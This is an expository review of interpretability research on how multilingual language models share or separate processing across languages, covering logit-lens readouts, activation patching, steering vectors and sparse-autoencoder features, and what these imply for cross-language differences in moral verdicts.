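# Shared and language-specific processing in multilingual language models, and what it implies about their values

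## What happens between a prompt and a reply in a multilingual model

A multilingual language model is a single neural network that reads and writes many languages. Its developers train it on text from all of them together, and it uses the same set of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) whether a question is in French, Hindi or English. The developers don't build a separate part for each language. Researchers study how much of the model's internal processing is shared across languages and how much is specific to one. This matters for values as well as for grammar and facts, because one model can judge the same case differently in two languages.

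Li, Kang and De Bie (2026), in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, describe such a case. Wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend, a recovering addict he has dated for six months, unless she first takes a paternity test. One model's verdict was against the parents' ultimatum when the story was in English, but in their favor when it was in a standard Chinese translation. In another story, a couple ask relatives who are staying with them to stop showering together. The English verdict went against the hosts for restricting guests under extreme stress, while the Chinese verdict favored them on the grounds that homeowners may set basic rules. The researchers picked these examples because they are stark, but about a fifth of all verdicts changed between all-English and all-Chinese versions of the task in the nine models they tested most fully.

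Other tests find smaller differences between languages. The journalist Kelsey Piper (2025), in *Do AIs think differently in different languages?*, put 15 questions to three chatbots in six languages and found most of the answers strikingly similar. The clearest exception was the Chinese model DeepSeek, which encouraged a would-be protester in English but, in Chinese, also tried to talk the person out of going. Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (July 2026) covered 309,815 conversations with its Claude models in 20 languages. After controlling for task, topic and users' expressed values, it found that Claude leaned most towards warmth in Hindi and Arabic and most towards rigor in English and Russian. Anthropic does not yet know which properties of its training data produce the difference.

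Researchers disagree about where such differences come from. Labat et al. (2026) ask whether a multilingual model answers value-laden questions like one consistent polyglot or like many monolingual models. Inside the model, the difference might arise only when the model puts its answer into words, or the prompt language might already have shifted a shared internal state, or the model might represent values separately for each language. Researchers can't tell which of these happened from the replies alone, since all three could produce the same pair of verdicts.

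### From text to vectors and back

When a multilingual model receives the French prompt "Le contraire de petit est" ("The opposite of small is"), a program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. This prompt might yield five tokens, one for each word, but a rarer word would break into several. The model then uses a table to look up each token's embedding, a long list of numbers (a vector) that it learned in training. At this stage, "petit" and "small" are separate entries in the table.

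The vectors now pass through a stack of layers. The architecture behind nearly all current language models, the transformer, has a simple rule for this, which Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, set out formally. Each layer computes something and adds it to what is already there:

h(next layer) = h + layer(h)

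Here h is the vector at one token position. The notation leaves out the vectors at earlier positions, which a layer also uses. A step called attention brings in information from those positions, and a small network called an MLP then transforms the result. The embedding at "est" contains nothing about size or opposites, so attention has to bring that in from "contraire" and "petit". Over many layers, the vector at "est" comes to hold what the model needs to predict the next word.

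Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Each layer reads from it and adds its output to it, so whatever an early layer contributes stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it. A trace of the prompt language can therefore persist through many layers, alongside the meaning of the sentence.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by an unembedding matrix, which produces one score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

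P(token) = e^(score of that token) / sum of e^(score) over all tokens

Suppose the vocabulary had only three entries, with a score of 5 for "grand", 3 for "gros" and 1 for the English "big". The exponentials of these scores are about 148.4, 20.1 and 2.7, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of about 87%, 12% and 2%. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the computation again for the next one, so every word of a reply becomes input for the words after it. If a model writes out its reasoning before a verdict, the verdict depends on that reasoning and on the language the reasoning is written in.

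The model has to interpret the French tokens at the start and choose "grand" over "big" at the end. *When Meanings Meet* (Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues, 2026) summarises an account, proposed by several groups, of what happens in between. The model maps the input language into a shared space of concepts, processes the concepts there, and maps the result into the output language. The middle layers are those between the layers that mainly read the input and the layers that mainly prepare the next token. A shared representation is an internal state or direction that has the same meaning whichever language the text is in. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports a real case similar to the French prompt above. When Claude 3.5 Haiku had to give the opposite of "small" in several languages, the same core components for smallness and oppositeness were active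 each time.

None of this shows where a moral judgement forms. A judgement about a paternity test could form in the layers that process concepts shared across languages and still depend on the language of the prompt, if the state those layers process includes information about that language.

### Directions, features and steering

A residual stream vector has hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show how researchers work with it. Let the first number stand for size, from small to large, and the second for language, with French positive and English negative. Then four words might have these invented positions:

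| Word | Size | Language |
|---|---|---|
| petit | −2 | 1 |
| grand | 2 | 1 |
| small | −2 | −1 |
| big | 2 | −1 |

Each axis here is a direction that carries one kind of information. In this literature, a feature is a learned direction or unit that is active for one recognisable concept or property. In real models, a feature is usually a direction involving many of the vector's numbers, rarely just one, and researchers need special methods to find it.

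Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point the same way. It is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers, divided by the product of their lengths, and it ranges from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (the same direction). For the translations "petit" and "small", the sum is 4 − 1 = 3 and both lengths are √5, so the similarity is 3/5 = 0.6. It is below 1 only because the words are in different languages. For the opposites "petit" and "grand", the similarity is −0.6.

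This measure can be high even for words with different meanings. If all four words also have a third number, 10, which has nothing to do with size or language, the similarity of "petit" and "small" rises to 0.98, and that of "petit" and "grand" rises to 0.92. A high similarity between a French and an English sentence therefore means little unless we know how similar unrelated sentences are in the same layer.

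Directions also offer a way to change what a model does. The average of the two words for large is (2, 0) and the average of the two for small is (−2, 0). Subtracting one from the other gives (4, 0), which is a steering vector: a direction that an experimenter adds to the residual stream to push behaviour one way. Veselovsky and colleagues use this difference of averages in their own steering, with a strength factor α:

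h(steered) = h + α · v

With α = 1, "petit" moves from (−2, 1) to (2, 1), which is "grand", so the meaning flips but the word is still French. With α = 0.5, it moves only to (0, 1), halfway between small and large. If values had a direction like this that was the same in every language, an experimenter could find it with English prompts and use it to change answers in Hindi.

### Reading a state, changing it, and reading the reply

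Much of the disagreement about multilingual models arises because studies use different kinds of evidence. One kind comes from reading the model's internal state. A researcher may train a simple classifier to recover a property from the vectors, compare vectors by cosine similarity, or apply the model's output step to an intermediate layer (the logit lens) to see which words already score highly. These methods are correlational, so they can show that information is present in the state but not whether the model uses it.

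The two can come apart. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* tested this with an odd instruction.

A 2026 paper describes an experiment in which Claude models were told to think about a given word while writing an unrelated sentence. The word's concept appeared in every model's internal states, but in some models, including Opus 4 and 4.1, it had faded to its baseline level by the final layer and had effectively no influence on the output. The size of an internal difference is also an unreliable guide to its effect on the output. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) reports that two rewordings of a question can both shift the internal state substantially while only one of them changes the answer.

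A readout of a model's internal state can mislead about when an error arises. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026), the small model Llama-3.2-3B had to count repeated tokens, and the right answer was 10. It answered 14 with the original instruction and 10 with a "how many" wording. Under both wordings, the logit lens gave 10 for the state entering layer 26, a late layer. The paper places the trigger for the error before layer 26, although the readout makes the error look as if it arises only at the end. Its reasoning is that the readable value at that layer was the same in both runs, so something else must have set them apart. Similarly, if the French and English states seem to hold the same judgement, the prompt language may still have affected them in a way the readout misses.

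Researchers can get causal evidence by changing one of a model's internal states and observing how its answer changes. In activation patching, they record a state during one run of the model and write it over the corresponding state in another. Körner and colleagues illustrate this with a prompt that asks for the French translation of the Estonian word for "skirt". They replace the state at that word with an average of states from runs in which the model was translating "mill" from Spanish to English and from Polish to Russian. The model can then produce "moulin", the French for "mill". The concept changes while the output language stays French, even though the inserted states came from runs that involved neither French nor Estonian. A representation tied to one language could not have this effect. Körner and colleagues point out that many earlier studies of shared components did not include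 a causal test.

Anthropic did something similar within one language. Asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, Claude answered "Austin"; when the researchers replaced its internal concepts for Texas with those for California, it answered "Sacramento". Such experiments need controls, because almost any large enough disturbance will change something. *Many Perturbations* compared a targeted change to a single attention component in a Qwen model, which corrected 13 of 27 wrong answers, with 108 matched changes in random directions, which corrected none. Even a well-controlled intervention can put the model in a state that no ordinary prompt would produce. Anthropic also says its method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts.

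The remaining evidence is the model's answers, refusals and explanations of itself. Users see these directly, and they are indispensable for measuring whether values differ between languages, but they are a poor guide to how the model produces them. For example, Claude adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths, one that estimates the sum and one that computes the last digit, but when a user asks how it did this, it describes carrying the 1.

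Li and colleagues learned more than most from written output alone by varying the language of the story and the language of the written reasoning separately. A model might read a story in English and reason about it in Chinese, for example. On 847 dilemmas from an English-language Reddit forum, changing the reasoning language moved the share of guilty verdicts by 7.16 percentage points on average, and changing the story language moved it by 3.46. On 1,048 dilemmas of Chinese origin, the figures were 6.88 and 3.34.

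The design does not show that the difference arises late, in the wording. Written reasoning comes before the verdict and feeds into it, so its language can alter the internal state from which the verdict follows. The instruction also told the model, "You are a native Chinese speaker who thinks exclusively in Chinese", which may evoke a persona as well as a language. The two-to-one ratio holds only for average shifts. When Li and colleagues counted how many individual verdicts flipped, the two manipulations had roughly equal effects on the Reddit stories, and on the Chinese ones the story language mattered more in four of the nine models. They present the result as evidence about behaviour and make no claim about internal computation.

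Piper noticed that Claude Sonnet 4.5, when used in a chat window, reasoned in English about questions in other languages and then answered in the user's language. She suggests this might explain why its answers varied so little. Prompting such a model in different languages doesn't show how its answers would differ if it also reasoned in those languages.

### The earlier history: mBERT

Research on shared representations began before chatbots. In 2018 Google released mBERT, a multilingual version of its BERT model. It is an encoder, which learns by filling in hidden words and does not write replies. It was trained on Wikipedia in 104 languages, with no parallel text (sentences matched with their translations) and no markers of which language it was reading. In *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?*, Pires, Schlinger and Garrette (2019) trained it further to label parts of speech in Urdu.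 It then labelled Hindi with 91% accuracy, although it had seen no labelled Hindi and the two languages use different scripts. Accuracy from English to Japanese was only 49%, perhaps because the word order differs. They also averaged the difference between the internal states of English sentences and those of their German translations. Adding this average vector to an English sentence's internal state led to the correct German sentence more than half the time in all but the lowest layers, much as adding (0, 2) turns "small" into "petit" in the example above. Accuracy fell again in the last few layers, where the model may need more language-specific information to predict a word.

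Wu and Dredze (2019), in *Beto, Bentz, Becas*, found that mBERT transferred well on five tasks across 39 languages, but that a simple classifier could still identify the language from every layer they tested, with about 96% accuracy. One suspected cause of this transfer was vocabulary that languages have in common, such as "DNA". Wu, Conneau and colleagues (2019), in *Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models*, tested this by training their own small bilingual models. Removing all shared vocabulary lowered scores by about one point on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, while giving each language its own copy of the bottom six of eight layers lowered them by nearly 23. They could also use a simple linear map to align models trained separately on single languages, which suggests that the models had developed similarly shaped representations without sharing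 any parameters.

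## Features and circuits that many languages share

The mBERT studies did not establish whether a chatbot uses steps shared across languages when it writes a reply. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) looks for such steps in the earlier antonym example, tracing how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "The opposite of 'small' is" in English, French and Chinese.

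### The opposite of "small" in three languages

Single neurons are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The team therefore trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the output of Claude's MLPs using 30 million features, only a few of which are active at once. Many of these features have a recognisable meaning. For each prompt, the team drew an attribution graph, a diagram of how the active features contributed to one another and to the predicted word, and removed the parts that contributed little. Because the graph describes the substitute network and not Claude itself, they treated it as a hypothesis and tested it by changing features inside Claude.

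The circuits in the three graphs were similar but not identical. In each, features for small size became active at the word for "small", and features for opposites became active at the end of the prompt. The two groups together activated features for large size. In parallel, other features detected the language of the text and helped to select "big" or its French or Chinese equivalent. The team calls these three parts the operation (finding an opposite), the operand (small) and the language. Of the 27 features in the multilingual parts of the graphs, 20 were active in all three prompts, but only 10 contributed enough to stay in all three graphs after the trimming.

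If the operation, the operand and the language are separable, changing one should leave the other two alone. To change the operation, the researchers suppressed the features for opposites and activated synonym features taken from an English prompt that asked for a synonym of "small". Claude then gave a synonym of "small" in the language of each prompt. To change the operand, they replaced the size features with heat features from an English prompt about "hot", and Claude gave the opposite of "hot" in each language. To change the language, they swapped the early features that detect it, and Claude gave an answer with the same meaning in the new language.

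The new features in the first two swaps came from English prompts. If those features worked only in English, they should not have produced sensible results in French or Chinese.

However, the operation swap required activating the synonym features more strongly than any ordinary prompt would. The researchers set them to about 6 times their activation in the original synonym prompt, and the answer only began to change at about 4 times. This threshold was similar in all three languages, which suggests that the features have about the same influence in each. The swap may have needed such strong activation because the researchers had found only some of the features that represent the operation and had to outweigh the rest.

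Another limitation is that the features for opposites in this example seem to work partly by changing where the model's attention goes, which the attribution graph can't show. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the cases they published are successes. According to a joint report by several laboratories, with an introduction by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, other groups have since rebuilt the method for small open models and reproduced many of the original findings. The laboratories add that a graph records one computation on one prompt and may not reveal the general procedure behind it.

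The antonym circuit is a simple case for the question about values, because the language affects the choice of word but not the meaning of the answer. "Small" has the same opposite in every language, so the example can't show what happens when a model's training texts in two languages favour different answers.

### How much of the processing overlaps

To see whether sharing goes beyond a few short prompts, the team took paragraphs on many topics, had Claude translate them into French and Chinese, and recorded which features became active anywhere in each version. For each pair of translations and each layer, they calculated:

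overlap = features active in both versions / features active in either version

Suppose features A, B, C and D are active in an English paragraph and B, C, D and E are active in its French translation. Three features are active in both and five in at least one, so the overlap is 3/5, or 0.6. The researchers compared the overlap between a paragraph and its translation with the overlap between unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages, because some features are active in almost any text.

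The overlap in features between languages was low in the first and last layers and higher in the middle. It was also higher in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, and the increase was especially large for English and Chinese and for French and Chinese, pairs that don't share an alphabet. Anthropic reports that Haiku shares more than twice the proportion of its features between languages as the smaller model does. The comparison involves only two models, so it is weak evidence that larger models generally share more features.

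Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) reports that the overlap in active features between languages rises with the length of the text. Faint or irrelevant activations, such as those of features that track position in the text, could be inflating the score. Alternatively, the model could be building a fuller representation of the meaning as it reads. The team measured the overlap between the first sentences of matching English and French paragraphs, and between the last sentences, which are not longer on average. The last sentences overlapped more. When the paragraphs were unrelated, the last sentences overlapped less than the first. Both results fit the second explanation, although Anthropic presents them as preliminary. If that explanation is right, a one-line survey question may draw on less shared processing than a long moral dilemma does.

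Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, found a similar pattern with a different measure. They trained small models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, and counted how often each feature was active in each language. If p is the share of a feature's active sequences that are in a given language, its multilingual score is:

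score = −(sum of p · log p over the five languages) / log 5

A feature that is equally active in all five languages scores 1, one that is active in a single language scores 0, and one split evenly between two languages scores about 0.43. In the 12-layer models, the average score was low in early layers, rose sharply in the middle and fell again towards the output, whether English made up 20% or 90% of the training text. Meta's Llama-3.2-1B showed the same rise and fall, but the 4-layer models did not, and they may have too few layers for the stages to separate.

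### Moving a concept from one language to another

Overlap measures only show which features are active, so causal evidence has to come from activation patching. The "moulin" experiment by Körner and colleagues applies a variant of the method in *Separating Tongue from Thought* (Dumas, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) to a model at different points in its training.

Dumas and colleagues worked mainly with Llama 2 7B, a model with 32 layers. Their prompts give five example word translations and then a new word to translate. The source prompt might ask for the Italian translation of the German word for "book", and the target prompt for the Chinese translation of the French word for "lemon". The two prompts differ in concept, input language and output language.

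In the first experiment, the researchers copied the residual stream vector at the last position of the source prompt into the same position of the target prompt, one layer at a time. The answer depended on the layer:

- At layers 0 to 11, the copy made no difference, and the model answered "lemon" in Chinese.
- At layers 12 to 16, the model answered "limone", which is "lemon" in Italian.
- At later layers, it answered "libro", which is "book" in Italian.

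At the position where the model is about to answer, it determines the output language before it represents the concept. This is relevant to values because the vector already contains information about language when the meaning is added.

The second experiment changed the concept and kept the output language. The researchers copied the state at the word to be translated, from a chosen layer onwards, and left the end of the target prompt alone. The model answered "book" in Chinese instead of "lemon". All other starting conditions were the same, including the examples in the target prompt and its instruction to write Chinese, so the copied state must have caused the change. The swap worked when it started at any layer up to about 15. By later layers, the information needed from the word had already reached the last position.

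One doubt remained. The copied state came from a German word, and the model might have recognised it as German and translated it from German into Chinese. In that case the state would still belong to one language. Dumas and colleagues tested this by averaging. They collected states for the same concept from prompts with five different input languages (German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian) and copied in the mean. If each state is the sum of a concept part and a language part, then:

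mean state = concept part + average of the language parts

In the two-number example from the previous section, "petit" was at (−2, 1) and "small" at (−2, −1). Their mean is (−2, 0), which keeps the size and cancels the language. When the team averaged a model's states across five languages, the probability of the correct Chinese word went up. If concept and language were inseparable, the model should have been unable to translate that mean. Averaging over different prompts in a single language pair didn't help, so the benefit came from mixing languages. The team found the same improvement in several other models, including Llama 2 70B and Aya 23 8B, the latter trained specifically to be multilingual. Models could also write a dictionary definition from an averaged state, and these definitions were about as good as the ones they wrote when prompted normally.

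This is strong evidence that a usable common part exists. It doesn't show that the language-specific part has no effect, because averaging removes what would reveal one. The concepts were also simple, mostly things one could draw. Dumas and colleagues give the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods, as an example of the kind of word they did not test. "Honour" and "duty" might behave more like "Waldeinsamkeit" than like a simple word such as "lemon".

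A state patched from a successful run into a failing one might help because it contains the right meaning, or only because it contains a general signal about how to do the task. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, separated these two explanations in Google's Gemma 3 4B. They chose texts that the model handled well in one language and badly in another, and copied the state at the last position from the good run into the bad one. As a control, they copied in the state from a good run on a different text. Up to layer 16 (of 34), it made little difference which text the state came from, and the state mostly gave a general push towards English output. At layer 17, when both translations were into the same language, the state from the matching text raised quality by 1.79 points on a measure of overlap with a reference translation, while the state from the different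 text lowered it by 2.35.

The contrast was larger in a multiple-choice reading test. With the matching state, accuracy went from 22% at layer 16 to 71% at layer 17. With a state from a different question, it never rose much above 25%, the chance rate for four options. Four times out of five, the model gave the same answer as the run the state came from, even when that answer was wrong. However, the options were the letters A to D in every language, so the state may have carried a choice of letter and little of the passage's meaning. The translation result is better evidence for shared content, although its effect is smaller.

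### Shared grammar, and its limits

Grammar is a harder test of sharing than vocabulary, since languages mark number, gender and tense in different ways and some don't mark them at all. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 languages in Llama-3-8B, which Meta trained mostly on English, and in Aya-23-8B. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild a residual stream vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary.

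For each language and grammatical concept, the team trained a simple classifier on the state at a middle layer and identified the 32 features that most influenced its decision. They then measured the overlap between languages, again as the number of features in both sets divided by the number in either. The overlap reached 50% for some concepts. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages with grammatical gender.

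Removing every feature that was influential in at least two languages lowered the Llama classifiers' average performance to 61%, which is close to chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of those features lowered it to 64%, so that quarter accounted for most of the drop.

Brinkmann and colleagues also changed single features while Llama was translating between English, French, German and Turkish, to see whether it uses the same features when it writes. Raising or lowering one feature often turned a present-tense sentence into a past-tense one, or a singular into a plural, and rarely disturbed other grammatical properties, but for some concepts one feature was not enough. As in the Claude experiment, the team often set features far outside their normal range, and extreme settings could make the model repeat a word endlessly. Some features that strongly affected the classifiers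 had little effect on the text the model produced.

The word "shared" suggests a yes-or-no property. In August 2026, a study of syntax found something more gradual. Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, looked at three constructions across 15 languages and four models of 1 to 3.4 billion parameters. One was agreement between subject and verb, as in "The man near the cabinet is" and "The men near the cabinet are". The researchers searched for a single direction in the residual stream that controls the choice of verb. If b is the state for the first sentence, s the state for the second and a the direction (of length 1), they replaced b with:

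b + (s·a − b·a) · a

This swaps only the part of the state that lies along a. In the two-number example, let b be "petit" at (−2, 1), s be "big" at (2, −1) and a be the size direction (1, 0). Then s·a is 2 and b·a is −2, so the new state is (−2, 1) + 4 · (1, 0) = (2, 1), which is "grand", as in the steering example.

The team learned such a direction in one language and applied it in others. For example, a direction learned on English sentences could make the model more likely to continue the Italian "L'uomo vicino alla tavola" ("The man near the table") with the plural verb "sono". The effect was well above that of the controls, which included applying a direction to an unrelated construction, and it occurred even between languages with different scripts. It was weaker the more the two languages differed in syntax, for all three constructions and at every sentence position the researchers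 tested.

Syntactic similarity predicted transfer better than belonging to the same language family did. The languages that gave and received the most transfer, which Boguraev and colleagues call hubs, were those that resembled many of the others. The amount of training text in a language was less closely related to being a hub for two of the three constructions, but almost as closely related for the third, gender agreement of pronouns. These correlations are only suggestive, because each rests on between 7 and 13 languages. In agreement tasks, similarity between languages mattered somewhat more in the larger models. Anthropic's comparison had suggested that larger models share more across distant languages, but the two findings don't directly conflict, because Anthropic's concerns how many features are active in both languages, while this one concerns how well one direction works in both,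 in models much smaller than a commercial chatbot.

If directions for values behave like these directions for grammar, a value direction found with English prompts would work better in Dutch than in Korean. Results on verbs and pronouns don't show that this is true of values, but the possibility is a reason to test a value direction in languages distant from English before calling it universal.

### Features that look shared but can't be exchanged

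A feature may be active in both English and Chinese but do different things in each. The direct test is to swap its values between the two languages. If it does the same thing in both, the model's next word should hardly change. Bogdanov and Huang (2026) ran this test on five small models in *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, a workshop paper at the ICML machine learning conference.

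Each model solved school mathematics problems in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese. The researchers kept only the problems that a model had solved correctly in all six languages, and trained sparse autoencoders on its states at up to 20 layers. The autoencoders allowed 128 active features at a time. For a given problem, the researchers found the features that were active in both of two languages, replaced their values in one language with those from the other, and measured how far the probabilities for the next token moved. Their measure of movement, KL divergence, is zero when nothing changes. They subtracted the effect of the same exchange within one language and divided by the number of shared features:

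disruption per feature = (KL between languages − KL within a language) / number of shared features

They did all this twice. The first autoencoder learned only to rebuild the model's states. The second, the GI-SAE of the title, had an extra training goal that rewarded it for giving similar features to the same problem in every language. As a general measure of similarity, the researchers used centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two sets of vectors are arranged and is 1 when the arrangements match. The results differed sharply between models:

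| Model | Features shared, ordinary autoencoder | Features shared, GI-SAE | Rise in CKA with GI-SAE | Layers where GI-SAE lowered disruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11–62% | 16–67% | 0.19 | 11 of 11 |
| Qwen3-4B | 13–51% | 24–69% | 0.23 | 14 of 14 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4–6% | 1–17% | 0.57 | 7 of 17 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87–96% | 85–94% | 0.33 | 0 of 16 |
| Phi-3-mini | 1–17% | 9–39% | 0.24 | 7 of 20 |

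In the two Qwen models, sharing rose towards the later layers, and features that looked more alike were also easier to exchange. At layer 16 of Qwen3-1.7B, for instance, exchanging features changed the most likely next token in 24% of cases with the ordinary autoencoder and 7% with GI-SAE. Llama had the largest rise in similarity but showed a benefit at fewer than half of its layers, mostly the deepest ones. In Phi, only early layers showed a benefit.

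About 90% of Gemma's features were active in both languages, but this doesn't mean that 90% were interchangeable. Exchanging their values changed the most likely next token in 18% to 63% of cases, depending on the layer. GI-SAE raised the similarity score further and made the exchange more disruptive at every layer. Some disruption is expected when more than 100 features change at once, so these percentages can't be compared directly with Llama's, where the exchange involved about seven features.

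Across all five models, GI-SAE raised CKA at nearly every layer and lowered disruption at 39 of the 78 layers. Only the dictionary used to describe the language models changed, not the models, so a similarity score depends partly on the dictionary. This is also true of Anthropic's overlap figures, which count features in a transcoder's dictionary. The swaps of operation and operand are less affected, because their result is a word that Claude produced.

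In Bogdanov and Huang's experiments, some of the features that languages share do carry information about the particular problem. In most comparisons, exchanging values between two languages disrupted the model less when both were solving the same problem than when the values came from a different problem or were shuffled at random. But the most consistently shared features marked the structure of an answer, such as the end of a sentence or the verb that introduces the result, and had less to do with the reasoning in between. Only about 60 problems qualified for Llama and Phi, and the largest model had 4 billion parameters, so nobody knows whether a model the size of Claude would look more like Qwen or more like Gemma.

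A second study reached a similar conclusion by starting instead with features that recur and testing what they do. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrence Is Not Enough*, looked for features that start off a translation in Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 3 4B. They varied the source language, the target language and the language of the instruction, and in each model found 22 features that were active in all four search settings. Then they doubled each feature's activation, or set it to zero, and measured the quality of the translations. In each model, only one of the 22 consistently improved translation when doubled and worsened it when set to zero. The effects of the other 21 were small, in the wrong direction or inconsistent across settings.

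The researchers then tested the two successful features in 23 combinations of languages, some without English. Doubling Gemma 2's feature improved translation in all 23, by 1.00 to 7.46 points on a standard quality score, and doubling Gemma 3's improved it in all but one. Doubling is a much smaller change than the sixfold activation in the Claude experiment.

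## Whether the shared middle layers lean towards English

Features that many languages share could still lie closer to one language than to the rest. If most of a model's training text is in English, the model might turn every prompt into something like English, work out the answer there and translate it at the end. English would then be its pivot language, and the model might bring English-language assumptions to a question asked in Hindi. Alternatively, the middle layers might be neutral between languages, or they might hold abstract concepts that are merely closer to English than to other languages.

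### Words that appear in the middle layers

*Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) was an early test, using Meta's Llama 2 models. The models' training text was 89.7% English and 0.13% Chinese, though the Chinese share still came to about 2.6 billion tokens.

Their main tool was the logit lens, which a writer using the name nostalgebraist published in 2020. It works because the residual stream vector has the same length at every layer, so the unembedding matrix fits any of them:

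P(token at layer j) = softmax(U · norm(h at layer j))

Here U is the unembedding matrix and norm is the rescaling that the model performs before its output step.

In one example, the prompt gives four French words with their Chinese translations, then "fleur" ("flower") with the translation missing. The final layer of Llama-2-7B correctly favours "花", but several intermediate layers favour "flower", although the prompt contains no English.

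To see whether this was typical, the researchers used three tasks: translating a word into Chinese from German, French or Russian, repeating a Chinese word, and filling a gap in a Chinese sentence. They chose 139 words that are a single token in both Chinese and English, so that they could read off the probability of each version directly. In the largest model, which has 80 layers, translation went through three phases:

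- In layers 1 to 40, the lens gave almost random words, and neither version of the answer had a noticeable probability.
- In layers 41 to 70, the lens strongly favoured a few words, and the English version of the answer came out ahead.
- In layers 71 to 80, the Chinese version took over.

Results were similar for the smaller models and on the gap-filling task. When Llama only had to repeat a Chinese word, the Chinese version rose in probability alongside the English one. In the other languages, the English version still rose first on this task, though less clearly. The tokenizer may be one reason, since all the Chinese words were single tokens, compared with 55% of the French, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian words. The model may be less likely to go through English when a language has its own token for the word.

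Wendler and colleagues don't think that Llama 2 translates into English and back, and the invented two-number example from earlier shows why. Suppose that the output vectors for "grand" and "big" are (2, 1) and (2, −1), where the first number stands for size and the second for language. A state at (2, 0) represents large size in no particular language and gives each word a score of 4. If the state moves slightly towards English, to (2, −0.2), "big" scores 4.2 and "grand" 3.8, which softmax turns into about 60% and 40%. The top word is now English, even though almost all of the state is about size.

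The lens also misses anything that has no bearing on the next word. If the state has a third number, and every output vector has a zero in that place, the third number can be as large as we like without changing any score. Wendler and colleagues measured how much of Llama's state the lens could pick up, using a quantity they call token energy:

E² = average squared cosine between h and the output vectors / average squared cosine among the output vectors

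A typical output vector would have an energy of about 100%. Llama's states had an energy of about 20% until layer 70, rising to about 30% at the end, so the lens did not show most of what they contained during the English phase.

Wendler and colleagues conclude that the middle layers work in an abstract concept space. They suggest that the output vectors of English words lie closer to these concepts than those of Chinese words do because the model has seen so much English. On this account, English is a pivot "in a semantic, rather than a purely lexical, sense". The averaging experiment by Dumas and colleagues supports the idea of abstract concepts, since the model could use a mixture of states from five languages. But neither experiment shows whether the lean towards English affects what a model thinks about contentious subjects, a question Wendler and colleagues left to later research.

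### Free writing and steering

Single-word tasks are an unusual use of a language model. In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) had four models write whole sentences in English, French, German, Dutch and Mandarin. For each word in the non-English sentences, they asked GPT-4o whether the English words that the logit lens produced at intermediate layers included an exact translation or close synonym.

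When Llama-3.1-70B wrote in French about a boat on a lake, "water", "lake" and "sun" appeared in the middle layers before "eau", "lac" and "soleil" appeared in the output. The grammatical words "du" and "le" had no such English stage. This was the general pattern in Llama and in Aya-23-35B: nouns and verbs often appeared first in English, while prepositions and articles rarely did. The share of Mandarin words with an English stage differed considerably between models:

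| Model | Languages its developers trained it for | Mandarin words that first appeared in English |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B | 1 | 71% |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 5 | 69% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 8 | 55% |
| Aya-23-35B | 23 | 41% |

Training on a wider range of languages seems to reduce the reliance on English, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Mixtral and Llama also differed in French and German, which are major training languages for both models.

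The result for grammatical words can be compatible with the shared grammar features that Brinkmann and colleagues found, though the two seem to conflict. A feature for plural number can be active in many languages without making any particular English word likely. Schut and colleagues also suggest that a model may represent a concept in a shared form without using that form when it writes.

Schut and colleagues then tested the lean towards English by steering. For each topic, they made a steering vector from sentences about the topic and contrasting sentences, and added it to the model's activations as it wrote. A second vector pushed the model towards the right output language. They counted a sentence as a success if it included the target word and remained coherent. Topic vectors made from English sentences generally worked best, even better than those made from the output language. They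 argue that if the middle layers were neutral, vectors from every language should work about equally well.

Another possible explanation is that a model trained more on English may represent English sentences more precisely, so that their average gives a cleaner vector. The experiment can't distinguish this from a middle layer that is itself closer to English. Either way, vectors for the same topic from different languages had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, so the languages shared much of each vector but not all of it.

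Schut and colleagues also noticed that the lens sometimes gave sexually explicit words while a model was writing something innocent. In Llama this happened most often in Dutch, at a rate of 18.35%, against 6.25% in English. They suspect that safety training explains the difference, since Meta did it in eight languages that don't include Dutch. However, those languages don't include Mandarin either, and the Mandarin rate was only 7.19%.

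### Models that have seen more Japanese

If a pivot comes from the training text, it should change when the text does. *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (Zhong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) compared three models of the same size. Llama 2 was trained on almost no Japanese. Swallow is Llama 2 trained further on text that was 90% Japanese. LLM-jp was trained from the start on equal amounts of English and Japanese. The researchers gave the models translation, repetition and gap-filling tasks with 166 words. They extended the logit lens to words of several tokens by multiplying the tokens' probabilities.

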